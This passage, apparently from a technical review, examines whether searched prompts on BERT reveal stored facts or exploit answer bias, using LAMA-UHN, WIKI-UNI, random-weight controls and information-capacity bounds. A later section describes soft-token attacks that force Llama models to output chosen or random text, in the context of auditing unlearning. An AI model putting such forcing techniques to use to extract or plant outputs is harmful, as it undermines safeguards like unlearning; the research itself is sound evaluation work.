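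Poerner and colleagues therefore built LAMA-UHN ("unhelpful names") by applying two filters to LAMA. The string filter deletes every fact whose answer appears in the subject's name, as in "Apple Watch". This removes 12% of all facts and 81% of those about manufacturers, including the one about the BMW E9. The second filter applies to relations such as native language, nationality and place of birth. It inserts each part of a person's name into the template "[X] is a common name in the following language: ___", with "city" or "country" in place of "language" where necessary, and BERT fills in the blank. If the correct answer is among BERT's top three predictions for any part of the name, the filter deletes the fact. This removes over half of the facts about native language and nationality.

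On two of LAMA's collections combined, BERT-base fell from 29.2% to 22.3% after the string filter and to 20.2% after both filters. The researchers also tested a version of BERT that received a vector for each subject, computed from Wikipedia's text and links, instead of the spelled-out name. This version lost less than a point (from 29.1% to 28.2%), which suggests that most of BERT's loss came from the missing name clues and not from the remaining facts being harder.

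But LAMA-UHN barely reduces the searched prompts' advantage. In tests by Zhong and colleagues, OptiPrompt beat the hand-written prompts by 17.5 points on the full set and by 16.6 on LAMA-UHN (38.4% against 21.8%). This is weaker evidence of recall than it looks, because the filters don't remove the skew in the answers. Always giving the most common answer scores 23.8% on LAMA-UHN, which is slightly more than it scores on the full set and more than BERT-base scores with the hand-written prompts.

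### Prompts that give everyone the same answer

A pattern in the tuning facts matters only if a prompt can encode it. For six relations, AutoPrompt's prompt makes BERT-base give the majority label more than 95% of the time, whatever the subject. The genre prompt is "[X] freaking genre orchestra fiction acid ___", and BERT-base answers "jazz". Shin and colleagues' filter kept gold objects out of the prompt, so "jazz" does not appear in it. But acid jazz is a style of music, so having "acid" just before the blank probably explains much of why the model predicts "jazz".

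The third column of the table gives the approximate score for always predicting the majority label, taken from the per-relation results of Zhong and colleagues.

| Relation | Majority label | Always giving it | Hand-written prompt | AutoPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genre | jazz | 55% | 0.8% | 55.3% |
| Position played | midfielder | 42% | 0.5% | 41.7% |
| Position held | bishop | 27% | 8.0% | 27.2% |
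| Instrument | piano | 23% | 7.6% | 23.1% |
| Occupation | politician | 14% | 0.6% | 13.6% |
| Employer | IBM | 8% | 6.8% | 7.8% |

On these six relations, AutoPrompt's scores are almost exactly what it would get by repeating one answer for every subject. Its gains on them add up to 144 points, or about 3.5 points when averaged over all 41 relations. Nearly a third of AutoPrompt's 11.1-point advantage over the hand-written prompts therefore comes from prompts that produce practically the same answer for every subject.

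Readable prompts show the effect too. LAMA's prompt for position held is "[X] has the position of ___", and LPAQA's searched version is "[X] has the position of a ___". With the added "a", BERT-base answers "bishop" for 50.9% of the subjects, up from 9.5%, though only 27.3% of them were bishops. Accuracy on the relation rose from 8.0% to 16.1%. The bias toward "bishop" isn't apparent from the prompt's wording. LPAQA gave the majority label less often than the gradient searches did, possibly because it fit the tuning facts less well.

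### A benchmark with evenly spread answers

Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, drew a much harsher conclusion from this sort of evidence. They argued that a good LAMA score mostly measures how well a prompt fits the benchmark's answers, and that better prompts score higher simply because they fit those answers better.

A second benchmark, WIKI-UNI, gives almost no credit for preferring common answers. To build it, researchers sampled 50,000 triples from Wikidata for each of LAMA's 41 relations, kept those whose object was a single token in the model's vocabulary, and counted how often each object occurred. They discarded objects that occurred less often than the median and cut the others down to the median number of facts, so every remaining object of a relation has the same number. WIKI-UNI has about 70,000 facts, roughly twice as many as LAMA.

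With LAMA's hand-written prompts, BERT-large's accuracy fell from 30.36% on LAMA to 16.47% on WIKI-UNI. The five most common correct answers cover 48% of LAMA's facts and only 8% of WIKI-UNI's. But BERT-large's five most frequent answers made up 58% of its predictions on LAMA and still made up 52% on WIKI-UNI. Accuracy may have fallen partly because rarer answers are harder for BERT to recall, but that doesn't explain why the model kept repeating the common ones.

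To find out where the favourites came from, Cao and colleagues replaced the subject with a second blank, as in "___ was born in ___", and recorded the probabilities at the answer position. With no subject, any preference must come from the prompt and the model. They then compared this distribution of answers with the one BERT-large gave on WIKI-UNI when the subject was present. For hand-written, mined and AutoPrompt prompts, the correlation exceeded 0.6 in more than half of the relations, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. They call this guided guessing, in which the prompt fixes a range of likely answers and the subject influences the choice only moderately.

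They also measured how far each prompt's subject-free answers lie from the correct answers in LAMA. If $A(o)$ is the share of test facts with object $o$, and $Q(o)$ is the probability the model gives $o$ without a subject, the Kullback–Leibler divergence can be written as

$$D(A \,\|\, Q) = \sum_o A(o) \log \frac{A(o)}{Q(o)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions match, and it grows when the prompt gives low probability to answers that are often correct. The prompts with lower divergence scored higher.

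| Prompts, tested on BERT-large | LAMA score | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 30.36% | 12.27 |
| Mined | 39.49% | 10.40 |
| AutoPrompt | 40.36% | 10.27 |

The most striking case is work location, where LAMA's prompt "x used to work in y" scored 11.01% with a divergence of 19.07, while the mined prompt "x was born in y" scored 40.25% with a divergence of 2.21. The mined prompt scored nearly four times as high even though it is about birthplace. Similarly, for the relation "instance of", "x is a small y" scored 52.60%, compared with 30.15% for "x is a y", although the relation has nothing to do with size.

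### Fitting the answers or asking the question

These results leave little doubt that searched prompts fit the benchmark. That fit may not be mere overfitting, because the divergence also falls when a prompt makes the expected kind of answer clearer.

Let $T$ be the set of answers of the right kind, such as countries, and suppose that every correct answer belongs to it. Let $Q(T)$ be the total probability that the prompt gives to countries, and $Q_T$ the way it divides that probability among them. Since $Q(o) = Q(T)\,Q_T(o)$ for each country, the divergence splits exactly into two terms:

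$$D(A \,\|\, Q) = -\log Q(T) + D(A \,\|\, Q_T)$$

The term $-\log Q(T)$ shrinks as the prompt makes it clearer that the answer is a country. Only $D(A \,\|\, Q_T)$ depends on whether the prompt shifts probability toward the countries that happen to be common in the benchmark.

Suppose half the correct answers are Norway and half are Japan. One prompt gives the two countries a total probability of one in a thousand, divided equally, so its divergence is $-\ln 0.001 \approx 6.9$. Another gives them a total of 90% but splits it nine to one in favor of Norway. Its divergence is about 0.6, of which 0.1 comes from the first term and 0.5 from the second. The second prompt is more biased but has the lower divergence because it gives the countries a much higher total probability.

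LAMA's citizenship prompt, which scored 0.0%, has a divergence of 24.67. The prompt seems to fail because it invites an adjective ("Norwegian" for "Norway"). This is an inference that nobody set out to test, but another experiment by Cao and colleagues supports it. They put ten solved examples before the hand-written prompt, in the style of "Obama was born in Hawaii. Steve Jobs was born in ___". None of the examples contained the correct answer for the fact being tested, so they could not have raised the score by making that answer more familiar.

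On citizenship, the examples raised BERT-large's accuracy by 43.37 points and the share of answers that were countries by 84 points. Every answer that changed from wrong to right also changed from something other than a country to a country. The final score is almost the same as the 43.58% for "x returned to y", the mined prompt that Cao and colleagues had presented as a case of overfitting.

Work location turns out much the same way. The examples added 26.10 points, which takes "x used to work in y" from 11.01% to about 37%, close to the 40.25% for "x was born in y". The share of answers that were cities rose by 70.55 points, so with the original prompt BERT-large cannot have named a city more than about 29% of the time. "Was born in" may win mainly because it calls for a place, whereas a person can "work in" finance or a factory. The commonest answer, London, accounts for only about 15%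 of the test facts, so repeating it would not get a prompt anywhere near 40%. There are other possible contributions, of course. People often work where they were born, in which case a correct birthplace would count as a correct workplace. (BERT-base managed 29.8% with the original wording, so whatever confused the larger model affected the smaller one much less.)

The word "small" is harder to defend. "X is a ___" is already a prompt for what kind of thing X is, and "small" adds a claim that is false of many subjects. Presumably it favours answers such as "village" and "island" that happen to be common in the benchmark.

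Across all relations, the examples raised accuracy from 30.36% to 36.23%, but they did not help BERT-large choose among answers of the right kind. The correct answer's rank among those answers rose for 33% of facts, fell for 31% and stayed the same for 35%. So a model can gain several points on LAMA without getting better at choosing the correct city from a set of cities.

### Three sources of gain

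A searched prompt can raise the score in three ways:

- Specifying the question: the prompt makes clear that the answer should be, say, a country and not an adjective.
- Guessing from regularities: the prompt favours answers that are common for the relation, or that go with a certain kind of name.
- Entity-specific recall: the prompt brings out something the model learned about this subject.

Specifying the question is fair in a knowledge test because it gives the model no information about any particular subject. But if the model guesses from regularities that come from the tuning facts, the lower-bound argument fails, because $C(t)$, the number of correct completions, can then exceed $K$, the number of facts the model holds.

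One fact can involve all three. For Jens Evensen, a Norwegian, BERT-base predicted "Danish" with the hand-written prompt and "Sweden" with LPAQA's, which is the right kind of answer but still wrong. With AutoPrompt and OptiPrompt it predicted "Norway". That could be recall, but the Naive Bayes classifier of Zhong and colleagues also predicts Norway, based only on which tokens in a name tend to go with which country.

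Specifying the question also makes guessing more effective. On religion, BERT-base scored 0.6% with the hand-written prompt and 59.8% with LPAQA's, a bigger jump than on citizenship. But the most common religion is the answer to about 54% of the test facts, so once BERT is naming religions, it can get most of that 59-point gain by always answering with that religion. It could not do this on citizenship, where no country is nearly that common.

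*Take Care of Your Prompt Bias!* (2024) gives a rough idea of what remains when giving common answers no longer helps. The researchers first answered using only the preferences each prompt shows without a subject, then using the full prompt with the subject filled in.

| | LAMA | WIKI-UNI |
|---|---|---|
| AutoPrompt, preferences alone | 13.5% | 1.7% |
| AutoPrompt, full prompt | 43.9% | 20.6% |
| OptiPrompt, preferences alone | 16.5% | 1.7% |
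| OptiPrompt, full prompt | 49.4% | 23.1% |

Each prompt loses more than half its score on WIKI-UNI, but still gets over 20% of the answers right, where blind preferences would get almost none. OptiPrompt also scores higher than the 16.47% that Cao and colleagues got from hand-written prompts, though this is weak evidence because the scores come from different studies. Calling the prompts "merely overfit" therefore seems too strong. However, these scores don't show that the remaining gain is recall, because WIKI-UNI balances how often each answer appears but keeps names that hint at the answer.

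A bias toward common answers can also hide knowledge. In an example from *Take Care of Your Prompt Bias!*, the model gave the correct answer, "Muslim", only after the researchers corrected for the prompt's bias. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Alleviating the Object Bias in Prompt Tuning-based Factual Knowledge Extraction*, trained prompts to make all candidate objects equally probable when no subject is present. This reduced the bias and raised accuracy. So a searched prompt can score too high on facts that have the common answer and too low on the rest, and its total score doesn't show how large each error is.

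Youssef and colleagues say the source of the gains is unsettled. They mention another possibility, that searched prompts resemble the model's training text more closely, which would count as better recall.

### Unsearched prompts draw guesses too

Models can guess when given hand-written prompts too. In *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022) used only hand-written prompts to study how much BERT's answers depend on simple word counts in its training text.

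One of their hypotheses is that BERT gives whichever object occurs most often with the phrase, regardless of the subject. If MTV is the network that most often follows "debuted on" in the training text, BERT might answer "MTV" for any show. For the same subject and phrase, the researchers compared how often BERT gave the phrase's most common object with how often it gave the second most common, adjusting for whether the complete sentence occurred in the text. For BERT-base, being the most common object raised an object's chance of being the answer by 12.4 percentage points.

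Another hypothesis is that BERT gives the object that occurs most often near the subject, regardless of the rest of the sentence. To test this, Elazar and colleagues included sentences for which the usual answer should be wrong. For "Paris is not the capital of ___", BERT still answered "France". This effect was 18.5 points, while having seen the exact sentence in training added only about 3 points.

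The phrase's effect varied widely around the averages. Across 25 retrained copies of BERT-base, it was about 50 points for "genre" and "member of" and practically zero for citizenship. Elazar and colleagues could not retrain BERT on altered text for each comparison, so they estimated the effects from existing data, assuming that no unmeasured factor affects both the counts and the answers. They also point out that an educated guess is reasonable when a model has never read the fact. This is a weak defense of BERT's guesses here, because the facts come from Wikipedia, which was part of its training text.

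BERT already favors some common answers, such as jazz and bishop, before anyone searches for a prompt. The search only needs to find wording that triggers a bias that happens to improve accuracy on the tuning facts. For bishops, that wording was the single letter "a".

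## Running the same search on a network that knows nothing

Naive Bayes can predict some of the test answers from the tuning facts, and AutoPrompt's "jazz" and "bishop" prompts show that a search can exploit the crudest patterns in those facts. To measure how many correct answers a search can produce this way, Zhong and colleagues ran the random-model control. They kept BERT's architecture, replaced its trained weights with random numbers, searched for prompts on the usual tuning facts, and scored the results on LAMA.

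A network with random weights holds no facts, so $K = 0$ for every relation in the notation of the lower-bound argument. If a prompt added no information about the test facts, then $C(t) \leq K$, and $C(t)$ would also be zero apart from chance hits, which are rare when the network ranks about 21,000 tokens. Any correct answers beyond chance must have come from the tuning facts through the prompt.

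A prompt can get an answer even from an untrained network. With random weights, the network still turns every input into a probability for each word in the vocabulary, and changing the input changes those probabilities. This is enough for a gradient search to adjust the prompt's vectors until "Antarctica" is the most probable word for any subject.

The idea comes from work on probing classifiers, which Shin and colleagues hoped prompts would improve on. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and trained classifiers to predict it. One classifier scored 97.3% on real parts of speech and 92.8% on the random labels, so its high score on parts of speech was weak evidence about the model. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, objected that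 fixed random labels make an unnatural task (a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb) and proposed removing information from the vectors instead. The random-model control applies this second approach to prompts. Researchers still use such controls with newer models. For example, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compares its classifiers with ones trained on randomized labels, on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

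### Three experiments with random weights

A fully random network is hard to optimize, so a search on it might miss patterns that a prompt could exploit in another network. Zhong and colleagues therefore added a second control, which randomizes only the token embeddings and leaves the layers above them as trained. BERT uses the same embeddings to read tokens and to score candidate answers, so the change affects both input and output. The layers receive "Dante" as an arbitrary list of numbers, so a prompt can't retrieve whatever they learned about Dante.

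In the third experiment, they fine-tuned both kinds of randomized BERT on the tuning facts, training all the weights instead of searching for a prompt. Fine-tuning adjusts about 110 million numbers, compared with a few thousand for OptiPrompt, so it gives a better estimate of how many test facts could be learned from the tuning facts.

Averaging the per-relation scores that Zhong and colleagues published gives these results on LAMA:

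| | AutoPrompt | OptiPrompt | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only embeddings random | 4.0% | 20.3% | 25.8% |
| All weights random | 0.0% | 16.6% | 21.0% |

With all weights random, OptiPrompt scored 16.6%, and nearly all of its correct answers (15.9 points) were the majority label. The main exception was the relation for languages spoken, where it scored 25.3% and the majority label accounted for only 7.3 points. There, the prompt made the network answer English for some people and French for others. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether the answers varied at random or depended on the people's names.

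When only the embeddings are random, OptiPrompt does more than repeat one answer. On the relation "applies to jurisdiction", which includes facts such as (Governor of Tasmania, applies to jurisdiction, Tasmania), it scored 42.8%, compared with 9.6% when all the weights were random. The answer is often part of the subject's name, and the trained layers may have kept a general ability to copy a token from one position to another, even with random embeddings. If so, some of these answers depend on a copying skill that BERT learned in training, not on knowledge of the facts.

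Zhong and colleagues also compared several models on a matched test set, limited to facts whose object is a single token in every model's vocabulary. They collected new tuning facts with the same restriction. BERT-base scored as follows:

| | Trained BERT-base | Random BERT-base |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written prompts | 30.6% | – |
| LPAQA | 35.6% | – |
| AutoPrompt | 44.6% | 0.0% |
| OptiPrompt | 50.8% | 19.9% |
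| Fine-tuning | 51.9% | 19.8% |

For every five correct answers that OptiPrompt gets from trained BERT, it gets about two from a randomly initialized BERT with no training. The random versions of three other models gave similar scores, between 16.9% and 19.6%.

The survey by Youssef and colleagues cites two papers for the claim that optimized prompts can retrieve facts from random networks. The second is by Ishibashi, Bollegala and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Discrete Prompts*, but their experiments use a trained model, RoBERTa-large, and a different task, judging whether one sentence follows from another. The claim therefore rests on the work of Zhong and colleagues. What Ishibashi and his co-authors did find is that AutoPrompt's prompts transfer badly. Prompts tuned on one dataset scored 68.3% there and 36.1% on another dataset for the same task, where guessing among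 the three possible answers would score about a third. (This isn't peculiar to searched prompts. When they trained the whole model with a hand-written prompt, its score fell from 95.1% to 43.4%.)

### AutoPrompt's zero

AutoPrompt's prompts score 0.0% on a random network, which might suggest that whatever they get from a trained network was already there.

On a trained network, AutoPrompt's prompts do carry information from the tuning facts. On six relations, they make BERT give the majority label almost every time. The word "acid" can lead to "jazz" in a network trained on text about acid jazz, but in a random network it is one arbitrary vector among 30,000. AutoPrompt can only choose from those vectors, while OptiPrompt can move to any point between or beyond them. So AutoPrompt's score of zero on the random network probably means that the search failed there, which Zhong and colleagues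 also think likely.

The random-embedding control supports this reading. With this control, AutoPrompt scored 57.5% on continent, 30.3% on position played, 27.6% on genre and 26.5% on native language, all by giving the majority label. It also scored 8.9% on occupation, but not by giving the majority label, "politician". All the correct answers were "actor", which the network gave for 23.3% of the subjects. Its other frequent answers included "jet", "wool" and "smart".

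A trained network can also absorb far more from a prompt than a random one can. *Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) found this with GPT-2, a next-word model, using linguistic labels instead of facts. Soft prompts tuned to make GPT-2 name a word's part of speech scored 94.3% on the trained model and 13.1% on a random copy. Always giving the most common label would score 12.6%, so the prompts themselves appear to have learned almost nothing.

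Li and colleagues then gave every word a random label, as Hewitt and Liang had done. GPT-2 cannot have learned these labels from its training text, but the prompts still got 74.5% of them right on trained GPT-2, compared with only 7.7% on the random copy. Zhu and Rudzicz had argued in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) that randomizing the labels and randomizing the model are equivalent controls. Here the two controls led to opposite conclusions about the same prompts.

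The 74.5% doesn't carry over directly to factual probing. The prompts that achieved it had 200 vectors, while OptiPrompt's usually have five or ten. Those 200-vector prompts could also memorize a label for each word, because the same words appeared again in the test. LAMA's test facts are new, so a prompt can exploit only patterns that those facts share with the tuning facts. But the result suggests that the 19.9% from random BERT underestimates how much OptiPrompt can learn from the tuning facts when it uses a trained BERT.

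This weakens one inference Zhong and colleagues drew from the control. With OptiPrompt, trained BERT-large scored 52.7%, about two points more than BERT-base, while random BERT-large scored slightly less than random BERT-base (19.3%). Since BERT-large didn't seem better at exploiting the tuning facts, they suggested that it might really store 1 or 2% more of the facts. That follows only if the random copies are a fair guide to how well the trained models can exploit the tuning facts, and the GPT-2 result gives some reason to doubt that they are.

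### Four relations side by side

The averages hide large differences between relations.

| Relation | Hand-written prompt | OptiPrompt | OptiPrompt, all weights random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 25.4% | 86.3% | 72.3% |
| Genre | 0.8% | 63.6% | 55.3% |
| Capital | 62.1% | 61.3% | 0.0% |
| Place of birth | 21.1% | 20.6% | 0.3% |

On continent and genre, the search raised BERT's score by more than 60 points, and a random network can reach most of the final score by answering "Antarctica" and "jazz". On capital and place of birth, the random network gets almost no answers right, so BERT's correct answers there presumably depend on its training. But the search produced no more of them than the hand-written prompts did.

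Even on the continent relation, repeating "Antarctica" explains only part of the gain. Of the 975 facts, 270 have a different answer. The hand-written prompt gets 8 of these right (3.0%), and OptiPrompt gets 137 (50.7%). Much of this improvement probably comes from specifying the question. LAMA's prompt reads "[X] is located in ___", and for Snowdon BERT answers "Wales", which is true but isn't a continent. Once a prompt makes clear that the answer should be a continent, BERT can use what it learned about the subject, though it doesn't always do so. With OptiPrompt, for example, it answers "Antarctica" for Snowdon.

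Two other relations don't follow the pattern in the table. OptiPrompt raised the score from 31.3% to 57.8% on "country", and from 23.3% to 41.4% on the relation that places a subject in a state or province. The random network scored only 1.9% and 0.2% on these relations, so the gains are some of the better evidence that a searched prompt brings out information BERT already had.

### Easy facts and hard facts

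To extend this comparison to individual facts, Zhong and colleagues divided LAMA in two. A fact is easy if at least one of three models trained only on the tuning facts gets it right:

- the Naive Bayes classifier
- BERT with random embeddings, fine-tuned
- BERT with all weights random, fine-tuned

This makes 10,546 facts (31%) easy and the other 23,493 hard. "Easy" and "hard" describe how well the tuning facts predict the answer, not how well known the fact is. "The native language of Jan van Krimpen is Dutch" is easy because Naive Bayes predicts the answer from his name. "David Ben-Gurion used to work in Jerusalem" is hard, although all four prompting methods get it right with trained BERT.

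| Method | Easy facts | Hard facts |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 41.5% | 24.3% |
| LPAQA | 47.0% | 25.6% |
| AutoPrompt | 68.2% | 26.7% |
| OptiPrompt | 75.6% | 33.0% |

AutoPrompt beats the hand-written prompts by 26.7 points on the easy facts but by only 2.4 on the hard ones. Much of the 2.4 comes from one relation, citizenship, where LAMA's prompt calls for an adjective and gets nothing right. AutoPrompt scores 43.1% on the hard citizenship facts, but LPAQA's plain "[X] is a citizen of ___" already scores 31.9%. On the other 40 relations, AutoPrompt gains an average of about 1.4 points on hard facts.

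OptiPrompt beats the hand-written prompts by 34.1 points on the easy facts and 8.7 on the hard ones, and it beats AutoPrompt by 7.4 and 6.3 points respectively. Zhong and colleagues concluded that it is better both at learning from the tuning facts and at drawing facts out of BERT.

### How much of the gain falls on easy facts

Multiplying each gain by the number of facts in its group gives a rough count of the extra correct answers.

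| | AutoPrompt | OptiPrompt |
|---|---|---|
| Extra easy facts | 10,546 × 0.267 ≈ 2,816 | 10,546 × 0.341 ≈ 3,596 |
| Extra hard facts | 23,493 × 0.024 ≈ 564 | 23,493 × 0.087 ≈ 2,044 |
| Easy share of the gain | 2,816 / 3,380 ≈ 83% | 3,596 / 5,640 ≈ 64% |

These shares are approximate because the published percentages are averages over relations, so a relation with very few easy facts counts as much as one with hundreds. For example, the relation "capital of" has only one easy fact. The hand-written prompt gets it right and OptiPrompt gets it wrong, which lowers OptiPrompt's average gain on easy facts by 2.4 points. Counting the facts relation by relation instead gives shares of 81% for AutoPrompt and 68% for OptiPrompt. So about 80% of AutoPrompt's gain and about 65% of OptiPrompt's is on facts that a model could have predicted from the tuning facts alone.

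That leaves about 2 of AutoPrompt's 11 extra points and about 6 of OptiPrompt's 17.5 on the hard facts. These remainders could be too high or too low as estimates of how much knowledge the searches uncovered.

It could be too low because BERT may have stored the easy facts too. Of the 973 facts about manufacturers, 791 are easy, and BERT gets 94.7% of those right with the hand-written prompt, which nobody tuned. When a searched prompt fixes bad wording and BERT then recalls an easy fact, the gain is counted with the easy facts even though it comes from recall. On religion, the hand-written prompt got none of the 254 easy facts right, and AutoPrompt got all of them. AutoPrompt most likely did this by repeating the most common religion, but BERT had surely stored some of those people's religions too.

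The estimate could be too high because hard facts may still be guessable. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge this, and their results include a clear example. On the relation "capital", OptiPrompt scored 11.8% on BERT with random embeddings. That is about 83 correct facts, and none of them had the majority label. Only two of the relation's 702 facts count as easy, because the three models that define the split missed the rest. At least 80 facts are therefore in the hard group even though a prompt got them right on a network with random embeddings. Many are probably like "The capital of Sarajevo Canton is Sarajevo", where copying part of the question gives the answer.

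### Why subtraction doesn't give the answer

A simpler correction would be to subtract the random network's score from the trained one's. On the matched test set, that gives 50.8 − 19.9 = 30.9%, nearly the same as the hand-written prompts' score (30.6%). One could take this to mean that the search uncovered nothing.

But the subtraction assumes that the trained model guesses exactly as many facts as the random network and recalls none of the facts it could have guessed. Suppose a relation has 100 facts, 70 of them with the same answer, so a random network can score 70. In the first case below, the model has learned 60 of the facts, 42 with the common answer and 18 with other answers, and gives the common answer for the other 40. In the second, the model has learned nothing about any subject but is good at guessing from names.

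| | Facts known | Score | Score minus 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows 60 facts, otherwise gives the common answer | 60 | 88 | 18 |
| Knows no facts, guesses well from names | 0 | 85 | 15 |

The corrected scores are nearly the same, although one model has stored 60 facts and the other none. The second case is a realistic worry because a trained BERT has learned from text containing many names, while a randomly initialized one has had no training.

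Individual answers can sometimes help where the totals don't. Zhong and colleagues drew ten facts at random from each group, excluding those with the majority label and those that every method missed. For Dude Harlino, an actor, the hand-written prompt produced "lawyer" and AutoPrompt produced the majority label, "politician". OptiPrompt got "actor" right, but so did Naive Bayes, which uses only the name, so the researchers attributed OptiPrompt's success to the name too. For the SNES-CD, a games console made by Sony, LPAQA's readable prompt was right and both gradient searches gave "IBM", so a search can also produce a prompt that misses an answer a plainer prompt finds.

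OptiPrompt was the only method to place Francis Hagerup's work in Oslo and William Lyon Mackenzie King's in Ottawa. Oslo could still be a guess from a Scandinavian name, as AutoPrompt's answer, "Copenhagen", seems to be. Ottawa is harder to explain that way, because nothing in King's name points to it. But BERT had answered "Canada" with the hand-written prompt, so it already connected him with the right country, and OptiPrompt's vectors may only have made it name a city.

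## How much a prompt can carry, and when it can force any answer

AutoPrompt and OptiPrompt produce shared prompts, which have to work for subjects not used in the search. A per-fact prompt is much easier to find, because the searcher already has the answer and needs only an input that makes the model produce it for one question.

Jiang and colleagues came close to this when they counted the facts that BERT-base got right with at least one of their candidate prompts, which amounts to picking a prompt for each fact after seeing which ones worked. But a few dozen English phrases can produce at most a few dozen different answers. Searches over vectors can choose from far more prompts, and they have made models output text that the models cannot have learned.

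### Recovering facts that a model never had

Some of this evidence comes from research on unlearning, which means altering a trained model to remove certain information, such as private data. Researchers have tested unlearning methods by searching for soft prompts that bring back the deleted text. *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) examines whether this test can tell a model that still holds the text from one that never held it.

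In *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024) used TOFU, a set of questions and answers about invented authors. One question they reproduce asks what Hina Ameen's parents do. The correct answer is that her father is a real estate agent and her mother a doctor. Since Hina Ameen doesn't exist, a model could learn this only from TOFU.

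Chen and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B as released, after training on TOFU, and after each of seven unlearning methods. For each question, they searched for vectors ("soft tokens") that, when added after the question, would make the model give the TOFU answer. When a search failed, they doubled the number of vectors, up to 16. If the test works, a model that still holds the answer should need fewer vectors.

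| Average vectors needed | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Never trained on TOFU | 3.07 | 3.11 |
| Trained on TOFU | 2.95 | 3.21 |
| After unlearning (seven methods) | 3.06–3.40 | 3.11–3.33 |

Llama-2 needed about three vectors whether or not it had ever encountered the authors, and none of the differences was statistically significant. (Llama-2 is the cleaner case because it is older than TOFU. Llama-3 came out later, so its training text might have included the answers.)

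The number of vectors is a crude measure of difficulty, though. It can only be 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16, and its standard deviation was usually larger than its average. It also depends on how long the search runs. When Chen and colleagues let each search run for 10,000 steps instead of 3,000, one or two vectors were enough for every answer. In a parallel test on Harry Potter trivia, leaving out three difficult prompts lowered one average number of vectors from 4.12 to 1.61.

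The significance tests were also weak. The lowest p-value in the TOFU comparisons was 0.509, for averages of 3.40 and 2.95 vectors on Llama-2. Given the published standard deviations, that p-value implies only about 46 measurements per model. With so few, a difference would be significant only if it reached about 1.4 vectors, nearly half the average.

So the study doesn't establish that taught, untaught and unlearned models are equally easy to steer, but the case against the test doesn't depend on that. A handful of vectors made Llama-2 describe the family of someone it had never read about, so getting an unlearned model to do the same isn't evidence that the unlearning failed. Chen and colleagues also trained a classifier on single-vector prompts, but it could separate the untaught model from the taught one only by overfitting, and its results on the unlearned models were inconclusive.

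The TOFU answers are ordinary English, which a model might partly guess, so Chen and colleagues also searched for prompts that produce random strings of the 94 printable characters (letters, digits and punctuation). One vector could produce 150 characters, and ten could produce over 400. They tried five strings at each length. Some searches had to restart from another random point, though none more than ten times. The paper sometimes gives these lengths in tokens and sometimes in characters, but characters must be right, since the researchers generated the strings from characters. They stopped at 400 because they lacked computing time, so the limit may be much higher.

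### Counting bits

Choosing one of $N$ options conveys at most $\log_2 N$ bits, so a prompt picked from $N$ candidates can carry at most that much information about the facts that guided the choice.

| | Calculation | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| **Prompts** | | |
| One of 40 English phrases | $\log_2 40$ | 5.3 |
| Five tokens from BERT's vocabulary | $5 \times \log_2 30{,}000$ | 74 |
| One BERT-base vector, 16 bits per number | $768 \times 16$ | 12,288 |
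| One Llama-2-7B vector, 16 bits per number | $4{,}096 \times 16$ | 65,536 |
| **Outputs** | | |
| One answer from LAMA's list | $\log_2 21{,}000$ | 14.4 |
| 150 random characters | $150 \times \log_2 94$ | 983 |

A Llama-2 vector has more than sixty times the storage needed for 150 random characters. AutoPrompt's five tokens, by contrast, could spell out only about five answers from LAMA's list. A relation has up to 1,000 test facts, so five tokens can't hold anything close to a table of answers.

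A prompt can still raise the score a lot with very little information when many facts share the same answer. Naming a single answer takes at most 14.4 bits, and on the genre relation, always answering "jazz" is right 55% of the time.

Capacity does limit overfitting, meaning that a prompt does well on the tuning facts by luck and then badly on new ones. Suppose a search chooses among $M$ possible prompts using $N$ tuning facts, and the new facts come from the same source. A standard bound (Hoeffding's inequality, applied to every candidate at once) says that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, the chosen prompt's accuracy on new facts differs from its tuning accuracy by no more than

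$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2M/\delta)}{2N}}$$

With 40 phrases, 950 tuning facts and $\delta = 0.05$, this comes to about 6 percentage points. With five free tokens and 800 facts, it is about 19. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar bound for transformers, the type of network that BERT and Llama belong to. It also shows that the number of tuning examples must grow with the length of the prompt. Otherwise, for some transformers and tasks, a prompt can succeed on its tuning examples and fail on nearly everything else.

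None of this separates recall from guessing. A prompt that makes BERT answer "Antarctica" every time generalizes perfectly well to new facts about continents.

### How much of a vector a model can use

The 65,536 bits measure storage, and a model's output may depend on only a fraction of them. If changing the last few binary digits of a number leaves the output unchanged, those digits don't add to the information the prompt can give the model.

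Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, measured the usable part. Like Chen and colleagues, they kept the model's weights fixed and tuned a separate vector for each text. They then compared how probable the model found the text with and without the vector:

$$C = \log_2 P(\text{text} \mid \text{vector}) - \log_2 P(\text{text})$$

If the model alone gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight, and the vector raises this almost to certainty, the vector has supplied about three bits. Adding up these bits over the whole text gives $C$. Here are the results for one vector on Llama-3.1-8B.

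| Text | Longest text reproduced | Bits supplied by the vector |
|---|---|---|
| Old books | 1,568 tokens | 4,866 |
| Fan fiction published after October 2024 | 1,568 tokens | 4,769 |
| Random words | 792 tokens | 4,541 |

"Reproduced" here means that the model predicted more than 99% of the tokens correctly when given the correct preceding tokens at each step, which is slightly easier than writing the whole text unaided.

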